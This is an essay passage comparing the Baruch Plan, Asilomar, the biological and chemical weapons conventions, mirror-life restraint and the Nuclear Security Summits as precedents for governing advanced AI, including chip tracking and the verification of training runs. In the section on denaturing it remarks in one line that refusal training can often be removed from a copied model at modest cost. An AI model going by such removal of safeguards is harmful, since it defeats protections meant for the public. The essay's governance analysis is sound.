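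Baruch's largest change concerned punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of any country that built a bomb or seized one of the Authority's plants. The UN Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto such a decision, but Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy so that no country could block the penalty. He reasoned that a government might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, which left little time for debate.

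He also left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he changed the order of steps to the Soviet Union's disadvantage. A survey of Soviet uranium would come near the beginning, but the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the whole system was working and the penalties were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what uranium the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process without losing much.

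Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Under his plan, described in the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy all stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations. The Security Council veto would stay. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that Gromyko told a closed meeting at the end of July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the Security Council could impose sanctions where necessary.

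The Soviet position then softened a little. In November 1946 Stalin approved a suggestion from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority vote, but he still refused to give up the veto over punishment.

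On 30 December, the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could also veto it in the Security Council. The vote was therefore not the triumph for the American plan that *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) called it in the next day's *New York Herald Tribune*. The Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, the commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and talks stopped in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August.

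### Why it failed

The quarrel over the veto took up much of the talks, but it is the weakest explanation for their failure. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, all thought the point had little practical value. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, and other countries could go to war without a vote. The veto mattered more to Moscow, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Baruch had told the American public so often how important the issue was that he had little room to compromise.

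The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's order posed a similar problem for the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any schedule could have made both sides feel safe while only one had the bomb.

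Inspection posed a similar dilemma, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have found the targets for an American attack on the Soviet programme. Fear of such an attack was reasonable, since several American generals argued in these years for using force before the Soviet Union got the bomb.

Mistrust made all this worse. Moscow and Washington were already at odds over Poland, Germany and Iran, and Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project, although historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy. But friendlier relations would have done little to change Stalin's plans. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway reads his later concessions as an effort to look reasonable while denying the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that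 Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's account does not settle whether Stalin wanted the bomb regardless or only because Truman had one. Historians also have much less material on Soviet decisions than on American ones.

Some historians suspect that the Americans never wanted agreement. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, describes a view that Baruch designed his plan as "an obvious propaganda ploy". The consultants, at least, seem to have believed in their version. By mid-1946, however, the administration had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating mainly so that Moscow would get the blame. The Soviet Union was also negotiating for propaganda, and to learn what it could about the American programme. The charge of propaganda is therefore more accurate for the talks than for the original design. Even a sincere plan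 could look like a trap to the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concluded that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

American overconfidence also reduced the pressure to compromise. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet atomic test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Officials knew little even about their own country's arsenal. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven.

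Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. Stalin's determination and the order of disarmament together seem sufficient to explain the failure, and the veto probably affected only how it looked. This counts against the claim that leaders can settle disputes that delegates cannot. Stalin controlled Soviet atomic policy so closely that only he could have made the necessary concession, but a summit would not have given him a reason to make it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably have failed. They can imagine success only in remote scenarios, such as equal military power on both sides or Stalin's death in 1945. Later leaders had more success with narrower aims, such as setting up a hotline and securing nuclear material.

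### An atomic agency for AI

Many people have since proposed a similar body for AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) lists proposals by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman in 2021 and by Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel in April 2023. Marcus's later writing shows that his support for an agency did not depend on believing AI would cause human extinction. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed the idea the following month.

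The IAEA, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the body proposed in 1946. It mostly leaves dangerous plants in national hands and sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The consultants had called that arrangement hopeless. They were too pessimistic, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though this is partly due to alliances and pressure from the great powers. But they were right that inspection was weak. The IAEA's inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991.

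Proposals for AI differ in the same way. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an organisation that would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, a role close to the IAEA's. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* discusses a 2024 work by Emery-Xu and colleagues that returns to the stronger idea of international control from 1946. Neither kind of proposal has much chance while the US government is pressing the G20 not to create new oversight bodies for AI.

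### Uranium and chips

The best argument for the analogy is that frontier AI also depends on something scarce and physical. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Governments could therefore borrow the consultants' best idea and make the operation itself illegal. If every large cluster of chips had to be registered, an unregistered one would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to work out what its owner was planning.

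In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check registered AI projects. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model during training. The developer would keep records of how the training produced that snapshot, and inspectors could test those records by repeating small parts of the training. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could quietly collect enough for a secret project.

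In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and programmes for whistleblowers. They concluded that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI without exposing each other's secrets, which would ease the dilemma that made inspection threatening to Stalin. But engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them against a government determined to cheat.

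The best argument against the analogy is that software can be copied. A thief can take a copy of a trained model and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so controls on training do little once a copy has leaked. Better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability, whereas the consultants could count on uranium remaining essential for decades. Chips also have millions of ordinary users, while uranium had so few commercial uses in 1946 that an international monopoly would have disturbed almost nobody.

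The history of denaturing is a reason to be cautious about technical fixes. Other scientists criticised the idea soon after the report came out, and by June even Baruch said that the public had overestimated it. It never became the safeguard the consultants had hoped for. AI developers now train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has a copy of a model can often remove that training at modest cost.

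### Owners, explosions and rivals

Private ownership makes an AI authority harder to create. The American government could offer the world its atomic plants because it owned them, but a government that wanted to do the same with frontier models would have to buy them, seize them or compel their owners by law. *Silicon Sovereigns* adds that international organisations are often badly suited to companies taking part directly, and often oppose it. That supports talking to company chiefs in some other setting, but it gives them no reason to give up their most valuable property.

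The harms of AI are also harder to see. By 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas informed people still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. Zaidi and Dafoe count this among the main differences between the two cases, and it probably makes public support harder to win. Hiroshima persuaded many people that the bomb needed international control, but it also persuaded Stalin that he needed a bomb of his own, and no agreement followed. A disaster that showed how powerful AI had become could likewise increase support for international control while leading some governments to seek that power for themselves.

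Nuclear rivals also reach a point where more weapons add little, because each can already destroy the other after suffering an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no such point for AI. A country may always gain by going further, whether it is ahead or behind. This is one reason to take seriously an expert's view in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating Cold War arms treaties.

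The task is easier now in one respect. In 1946 one side had the bomb and the other had nothing comparable to trade, so every schedule favoured one of them. The United States and China both have advanced developers and large data centres. If they wanted an agreement, each could open the same number of sites to the other's inspectors on the same day.

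## Asilomar and the Biological Weapons Convention

In the 1970s biologists set limits on their own new technique without waiting for politicians. Their success is evidence that specialists can sometimes manage a danger without leaders. In the same decade national leaders backed a ban on biological weapons, but it gave governments no way to detect cheating, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start.

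### Biologists stop their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Biologists call such combinations of genes from different species recombinant DNA. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard of the plan and telephoned Berg to object, because the virus might also cause cancer in people and the bacteria might spread it. Pollack later described the moment as a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (quoted in Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Berg dropped the experiment. By the summer of 1973, however, other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy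 gave the task to Berg.

Berg gathered a small committee for one day in April 1974. One member, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of work. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells. The signatories admitted that they had hardly any data on the hazards and that some worthwhile experiments would suffer. They also called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most such research in the United States, to draw up guidelines.

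Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It helped that the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who led the field and were giving up the same experiments they asked their rivals to give up. It also helped that university biologists could get credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it, which would have exposed the breach. Researchers therefore had good reason to believe that others were holding back, even without inspectors. They had no such assurance about military laboratories, which do not need to publish.

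### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. The journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The organisers did not ask governments to send official representatives. A few participants worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric, but most came from universities and public laboratories.

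The participants disagreed from the second day. James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA and had signed the letter calling for the pause, now wanted to end it without the restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, proposed what he called biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, in addition to walls and air filters. Some participants worked late into the night and had designed a safer virus by morning.

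On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what might happen to a laboratory if its work made someone ill, and warned that the government would insist on a say. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and Berg put it to a vote shortly before the noon deadline. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Supporters of summits say that deadlines produce decisions, and this one did, but it also cut short scrutiny of the statement.

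The final text's central principle was that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Level of risk | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
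| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to spread differently, cause more disease or resist treatment | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes fine sprays |
| Moderate | Organisms with a significant potential to cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside, weakened bacteria and viruses |
| High | Organisms that could do severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste air and water, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

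A researcher who wanted to copy frog genes in bacteria could usually work at the low level, using the safest bacteria available. The same experiment with mouse genes required the moderate level, because DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely to contain hidden viruses that infect people. A few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. The organisers expected to tighten or relax all of these restrictions as evidence came in.

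The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million should be able to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the rules.

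It is less clear how firmly the rules bound companies. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories in the field to comply. But Time's *Doomsday* (1977) describes industry laboratories as previously unregulated, and Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, explains a bill meant to extend the safety rules to privately funded work. Congress would have had less need for such a bill if the rules had already firmly bound companies.

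### Who was missing, and what nobody discussed

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist and expert on germ warfare, was the most important absentee. He had helped persuade President Nixon to end the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, found no sign that anyone had considered inviting him. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants personally, and historians have not yet studied how.

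The meeting also left out Meselson's subject, biological weapons. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore of MIT called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but excluded the question from the discussion. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons. The organisers left this out, partly because some participants objected to any limit on free inquiry. As a compromise, Berg proposed that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available, whatever their purpose.

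Nobody attended from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who thought molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely. The group sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Jonathan King, a member, thought a lone critic among 150 people would have been "a set-up". According to Brenner, graduate students were hardly heard from either.

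*CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that nobody came from the developing world and that the organisers excluded ethics. Participants did not discuss the deliberate release of modified organisms, patents, or the effects on farmers, all of which later caused bitter disputes over genetically modified crops. The public had been debating broader questions before the conference. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) traces arguments about cloning and eugenics to the 1960s and concludes that Asilomar narrowed them to laboratory safety. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days, but it meant the scientists did not address the people most likely to cause harm deliberately.

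### Restraint, or a way to keep legislators out

Berg later described Asilomar as a success that let geneticists push ahead without endangering public health. Jasanoff and her co-authors object that many American biologists used self-regulation to avoid legislation. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that this approach won scientists autonomy for a time but eventually made the public distrust them.

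The conference did not calm the public. According to Time, newspapers that had paid little attention to the subject printed alarming headlines. Kennedy held a hearing two months after the conference. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, got both universities to suspend their riskier work while a citizens' board reviewed it. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that some federal law would follow. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed.

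Scientists and universities worked for that result. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that Watson came to regret the pause and campaigned against any legislation. Harvard administrators lobbied for a clause that would let federal rules override local ones, and withdrew their support from one bill after an amendment weakened it (The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*). Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975 and later wrote the history of the conference, preferred guidelines because he could revise them more easily than a law. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff replied that an agency should not regulate research that it also funded.

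The charge that scientists were trying to keep legislators out fits the years after the conference better than the 1974 pause. No bill was pending then, and the signatories were giving up experiments they badly wanted to do. Fredrickson's argument for flexibility also proved right, since the NIH relaxed the rules for *E. coli* in January 1979, after years of experiments without harm. But because no dangerous organism emerged, nobody found out whether biologists would have policed themselves as well if the rules had become permanent and expensive.

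### A ban that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits governments from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Some biologists barely knew of it. Cobb writes that Baltimore said after the conference that a treaty against biological warfare would be a good idea, and an official of the US arms control agency called to tell him one already existed. In 1980 the convention's members confirmed that it covered recombinant DNA.

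The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch tried to remove for atomic energy.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took formal charge of the treaty, along with the United States and Britain. Before Asilomar, it had already begun a secret programme, code-named FERMENT, to make weapons with recombinant DNA. At least five Soviet scientists attended the conference. In the last minutes, one of them told the other attendees that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The speaker may not have known about the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Moscow did not admit to its weapons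 work until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme, but without them the Soviet Union could hide it and the United States could not prove that it had ended its own. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that America was giving up biological weapons. The problem was therefore at least partly one of assurance, although Alibek had an obvious motive to describe Soviet work as a response to an American threat.

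### The protocol of 2001

From 1995, negotiators in Geneva tried to strengthen the convention with a protocol, or additional agreement, on verification. Under the 2001 draft, governments would declare their relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of these sites, and members could request investigations of suspected violations. The aim was to make any government considering cheating less confident that it could hide the violation.

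By 25 July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part had spoken in favour of using the text of the protocol as a basis for agreement (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*). Then the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that Washington could not support it "even with changes", the Arms Control Association reported. His three main reasons were that the protocol would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons, would not make cheating easier to detect, and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

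Drug companies were the main owners of that business information. A company that makes vaccines or antibiotics may have spent years developing a strain of microbe and learning how best to grow it. An inspector who took a swab could carry away a living copy of the strain, and even a list of equipment might help a competitor. Companies also feared that a mistaken accusation would ruin their reputation. PhRMA, the American industry's trade association, had opposed routine visits to its members' plants but was more willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions.

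Mahley's doubts about detection carry more weight than the concern about trade secrets, which would have been a poor reason to reject inspections that worked. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and staff can clean them before inspectors arrive. Mahley had set out the government's worries to a congressional committee two weeks earlier, in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). At the same hearing, James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the original treaty talks, agreed that the protocol was imperfect but thought completing it would make the United States safer.

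The protocol might have failed even without Mahley's rejection. Some governments demanded looser controls on exports of biological equipment, which Western countries refused. The Acronym Institute also reported that diplomats suspected some delegations of praising the text only because they expected the Americans to reject it. But Washington opposed any legally binding protocol, not just this draft, and that ended the talks.

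Governments have not agreed on a replacement. A working group set up in 2022 was still revising its draft report after its ninth session in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). On 7 December, António Guterres told the group that AI was making biological weapons easier to obtain and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

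### Canberra and the chemical companies

Negotiators on chemical weapons faced a similar problem and solved it. Many ingredients of poison gas have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and ink for ballpoint pens. A ban with inspections therefore required access to private factories. In the 1980s the talks stalled over how to separate dangerous chemicals from legitimate ones and how to check compliance, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*.

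Australia's government involved companies early. By 1986 it had sent the negotiators a paper on a trial inspection in the chemical industry (CBW Events). In September 1989 it invited governments and chemical producers to a conference in Canberra. Prime Minister Hawke gave the opening speech (Hawke, 1989, *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons*), and Foreign Minister Gareth Evans chaired the conference. Representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers, who had previously disagreed about inspections, pledged to support a treaty. Tom Reynolds, the chief Australian industry delegate, said it was the first time the global industry had "ever made a statement on anything" (Los Angeles Times, *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*).

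The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspects military sites and private factories. Australia's foreign ministry reported in *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* that inspectors had worked in the country without exposing trade secrets or unduly disturbing business. In 2023 the agency confirmed that members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Inspection has not prevented every violation, however. Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

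Industry's presence explains some of this success, but probably not most of it. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) linked the rapid progress of 1989 to both the Canberra conference and a conference of governments in Paris that January. The Cold War was ending, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Iraq had recently killed thousands of people with gas, so the danger was plain. In 2001, by contrast, the American government was turning against several international agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

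Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and inspectors can track the ingredients, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from a few cells. Chemical companies also had more to gain from a treaty than drug companies did. Sales to Iraq and Libya had embarrassed the chemical industry, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside it. So companies came to Canberra partly because they were already becoming willing to help.

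The companies contributed political support and practical advice on inspections. When the US Senate debated the convention in 1997, the American chemical manufacturers' association argued for it, which made it hard for opponents to claim that they were protecting business. A similar conference for drug companies could have weakened Mahley's objection about trade secrets, but it would have done much less to answer the two objections that inspections would neither deter nor catch cheats.

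### Mirror life

Since December 2024 biologists have been attempting another Asilomar to address the dangers of mirror bacteria, this time before anyone has made one. Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" molecules and their DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and many antibiotics recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to stop it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

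Scientists were once more enthusiastic than fearful about mirror bacteria. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest research for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and they agreed that mirror bacteria were a strong candidate (*No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). An international group of scientists later warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause disease in people, animals and plants (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026). Some researchers who had considered making mirror organisms have stopped (Nautilus, *What to Know About Mirror Life*).

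In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists regulators, social scientists, artists and 60 younger participants. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the agenda, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) noted. Participants signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it posed no severe risk. Meetings followed in Paris and Manchester, and Vogel's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a later one near the US Capitol that included congressional staff.

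The scientists have not agreed on how far mirror research should go. Individual mirror molecules could make good drugs because they last longer in the body, so a ban on all mirror research would block potentially useful drugs. Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of Mirror Life* reported that some people were ready to abandon the goal of creating mirror organisms, while others thought restrictions would be enough.

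No formal moratorium has followed either. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global one, but Britain's main research funder merely added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, said in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reported. Some of the scientists behind the original warning now say in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough, because it would not stop someone who wanted to do harm. They have corrected the main omissions of 1975, but their task has been easier in one respect, because nobody sells mirror bacteria, so few people lose much by promising not to make them.

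### Why AI developers have not done the same

AI developers have far more to lose than recombinant DNA researchers did in 1975. Most of that research depended on public grants, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of its first companies, only in 1976. The rules were largely in place before investors had much money at stake, and the NIH could enforce them by withholding funds. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so governments would need a law, or control over chips, to apply similar pressure.

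An agreement ought to be easier to reach in AI because only a handful of companies train the leading models, whereas Berg had to persuade laboratories in many countries. But a company can break its promise and profit from a model that it uses privately, without publishing anything that would alert its rivals. Biologists had more assurance because they could look for violations in scientific journals. Companies that agree to hold back also face antitrust law, which did not prevent professors from postponing experiments.

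Inspecting AI developers would raise the drug companies' problem again, since a copied model, like a stolen microbe, would give a competitor the whole product. Following the Canberra example, governments could ask companies to help design and test inspections that protect such secrets. Australia's government was already committed to a treaty with inspections when it did this, so the companies could influence how inspectors would work but had less say over whether they came.

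Anthropic modelled its safety levels, which require stronger precautions for more capable models, on the levels used in biological laboratories. This commitment is voluntary, however, and the companies have kept training new models since their chiefs called for a slowdown in September 2026. The biologists stopped two narrow kinds of experiment before they met to decide how to resume. Even those who disliked the proposed rules had a reason to reach agreement, because they could not return to their work without one, whereas an AI developer can keep working while talks continue.

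## The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

The Nuclear Security Summits are the closest precedent in form for the AI summits. Between 2010 and 2016, the leaders of about 50 countries met four times to discuss a single catastrophic danger, nuclear terrorism, and the nuclear industry held its own summits alongside. President Obama proposed the first summit in a speech in Prague in April 2009, where he also set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years.

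A terrorist group could not realistically make the material for a bomb, but it might be able to build a crude weapon from stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). In HEU, at least 20% of the uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, a much higher share than in ordinary power-station fuel. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union supplied HEU-fuelled research reactors to friendly countries. At one point more than 50 countries held weapons-usable material, often without good security. By 2010 there were 18 documented cases of theft or loss.

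### Why a technical subject went to leaders

Officials far below a president normally decide how to guard a reactor or what fuel it should use. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) quotes a British diplomat's complaint about the Yalta conference of 1945 that "the Great Men don't know what they are talking about". Specialists already knew what needed to be done about nuclear material. But governments lacked the political will to make hard and often expensive decisions, according to Laura Holgate (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026), who designed the summits as an official on Obama's National Security Council.

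Many projects to remove highly enriched uranium or convert reactors to safer fuel were ready but lacked final approval, mostly for bureaucratic reasons. A summit gave ministries a deadline. Gary Samore, who managed the series in Obama's first term, thought the summits were valuable mainly because leaders wanted "some tangible achievements to display". Obama's popularity also helped, because foreign leaders wanted to be seen with him. In 24 countries that Pew surveyed, confidence in the American president rose by an average of more than 38 percentage points between 2008 and 2009.

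American officials also hoped to establish that leaders are personally responsible for their countries' nuclear material, as chief executives are for material their companies hold. Other governments weakened this idea in negotiations over the 2016 communiqué, which ended up with the sentence "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility."

### House gifts and gift baskets

Obama wanted a group small enough for a real discussion. Holgate's team chose about 50 countries from every continent, which together held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable material. The group was still so large that ten-minute speeches by every delegation at the first summit would have taken more than eight hours.

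The leaders' sherpas and their deputies, or sous-sherpas, therefore did most of the work between summits. The sherpas spent many of their meetings on seating and the order of speakers. Holgate, then the American sous-sherpa, led the deputies' talks on the communiqué and on what each country would pledge.

Every country had to accept the communiqué, so it contained many caveats. The organisers got round this by asking each leader to arrive with a national pledge, known as a house gift. These pledges were rarely spontaneous, as American embassies and senior officials had often asked for them in advance, sometimes offering technical help.

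From 2012, groups of willing countries also made joint pledges, called gift baskets. In 2014, 35 countries promised to bring their national rules into line with the IAEA's voluntary security guidelines, to accept outside reviews, and to put competent people in charge of security. China, India and Jordan joined them later. Countries promised less in other gift baskets. The Arms Control Association (2014) found that 42 of the 53 countries at the Seoul summit had signed at least one of the summit's 13 joint statements, but that many of the statements lacked structure and accountability.

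Nearly all governments reported at the next summit on what they had done, but nobody inspected the results. The governments had rejected a common form for the reports, so each could choose what to mention. According to *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018), the reports became longer and more precise over time.

Voluntary pledges suited nuclear security unusually well. A country that guards its uranium better is somewhat safer even if no other country does the same, and Tobey points out that it loses little by acting first. In terms of the earlier two-developer example, caution was already the better choice whatever the others did. The success of house gifts is therefore weak evidence that similar pledges would persuade AI developers to slow down, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its market. Pledges are better suited to precautions that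 benefit the developer taking them, such as protecting its models from theft.

### One pledge, from Kyiv to Seoul

On 6 April 2010, a week before President Yanukovych went to the first summit, Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council decided to give up the country's highly enriched uranium (HEU), according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine pledged to remove all HEU by 2012* (2010). In Washington, Yanukovych and Obama announced that Ukraine would remove all of it by the Seoul summit in March 2012.

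The White House's *Ukraine Highly Enriched Uranium Removal* (2012) lists the shipments. In May 2010, 56 kg of spent fuel left a research institute in Kyiv for Russia. In late December, three more shipments took 16 kg of fresh material from Kharkiv, 25 kg from Sevastopol and 10 kg from Kyiv. The last 128 kg followed in 2012, for a total of 234 kg (the individual figures are rounded). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine removed all HEU from its territory* (2012) reported that the final shipment crossed the Russian border on 25 March, the day before the Seoul summit opened.

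Ukraine received generous compensation for this. The United States supplied replacement fuel that could not be used in a bomb and agreed to build a neutron source in Kharkiv for research and medical isotopes. Britain helped pay for the removals.

The word "all" was also a slight overstatement. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Small amount of HEU remained in Ukraine* (2012), the two governments had agreed that Kharkiv could keep a little HEU for research, probably between tens and a few hundred grams. This amount is far too little for a bomb.

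The American programme that moved the uranium existed before the summits, and Ukraine had already converted its Kyiv reactor to safer fuel. But the council's decision came days before one summit, and the last shipment came a day before another. The work would probably not have kept to the same timetable without the summits.

### What the summits achieved, and what was already happening

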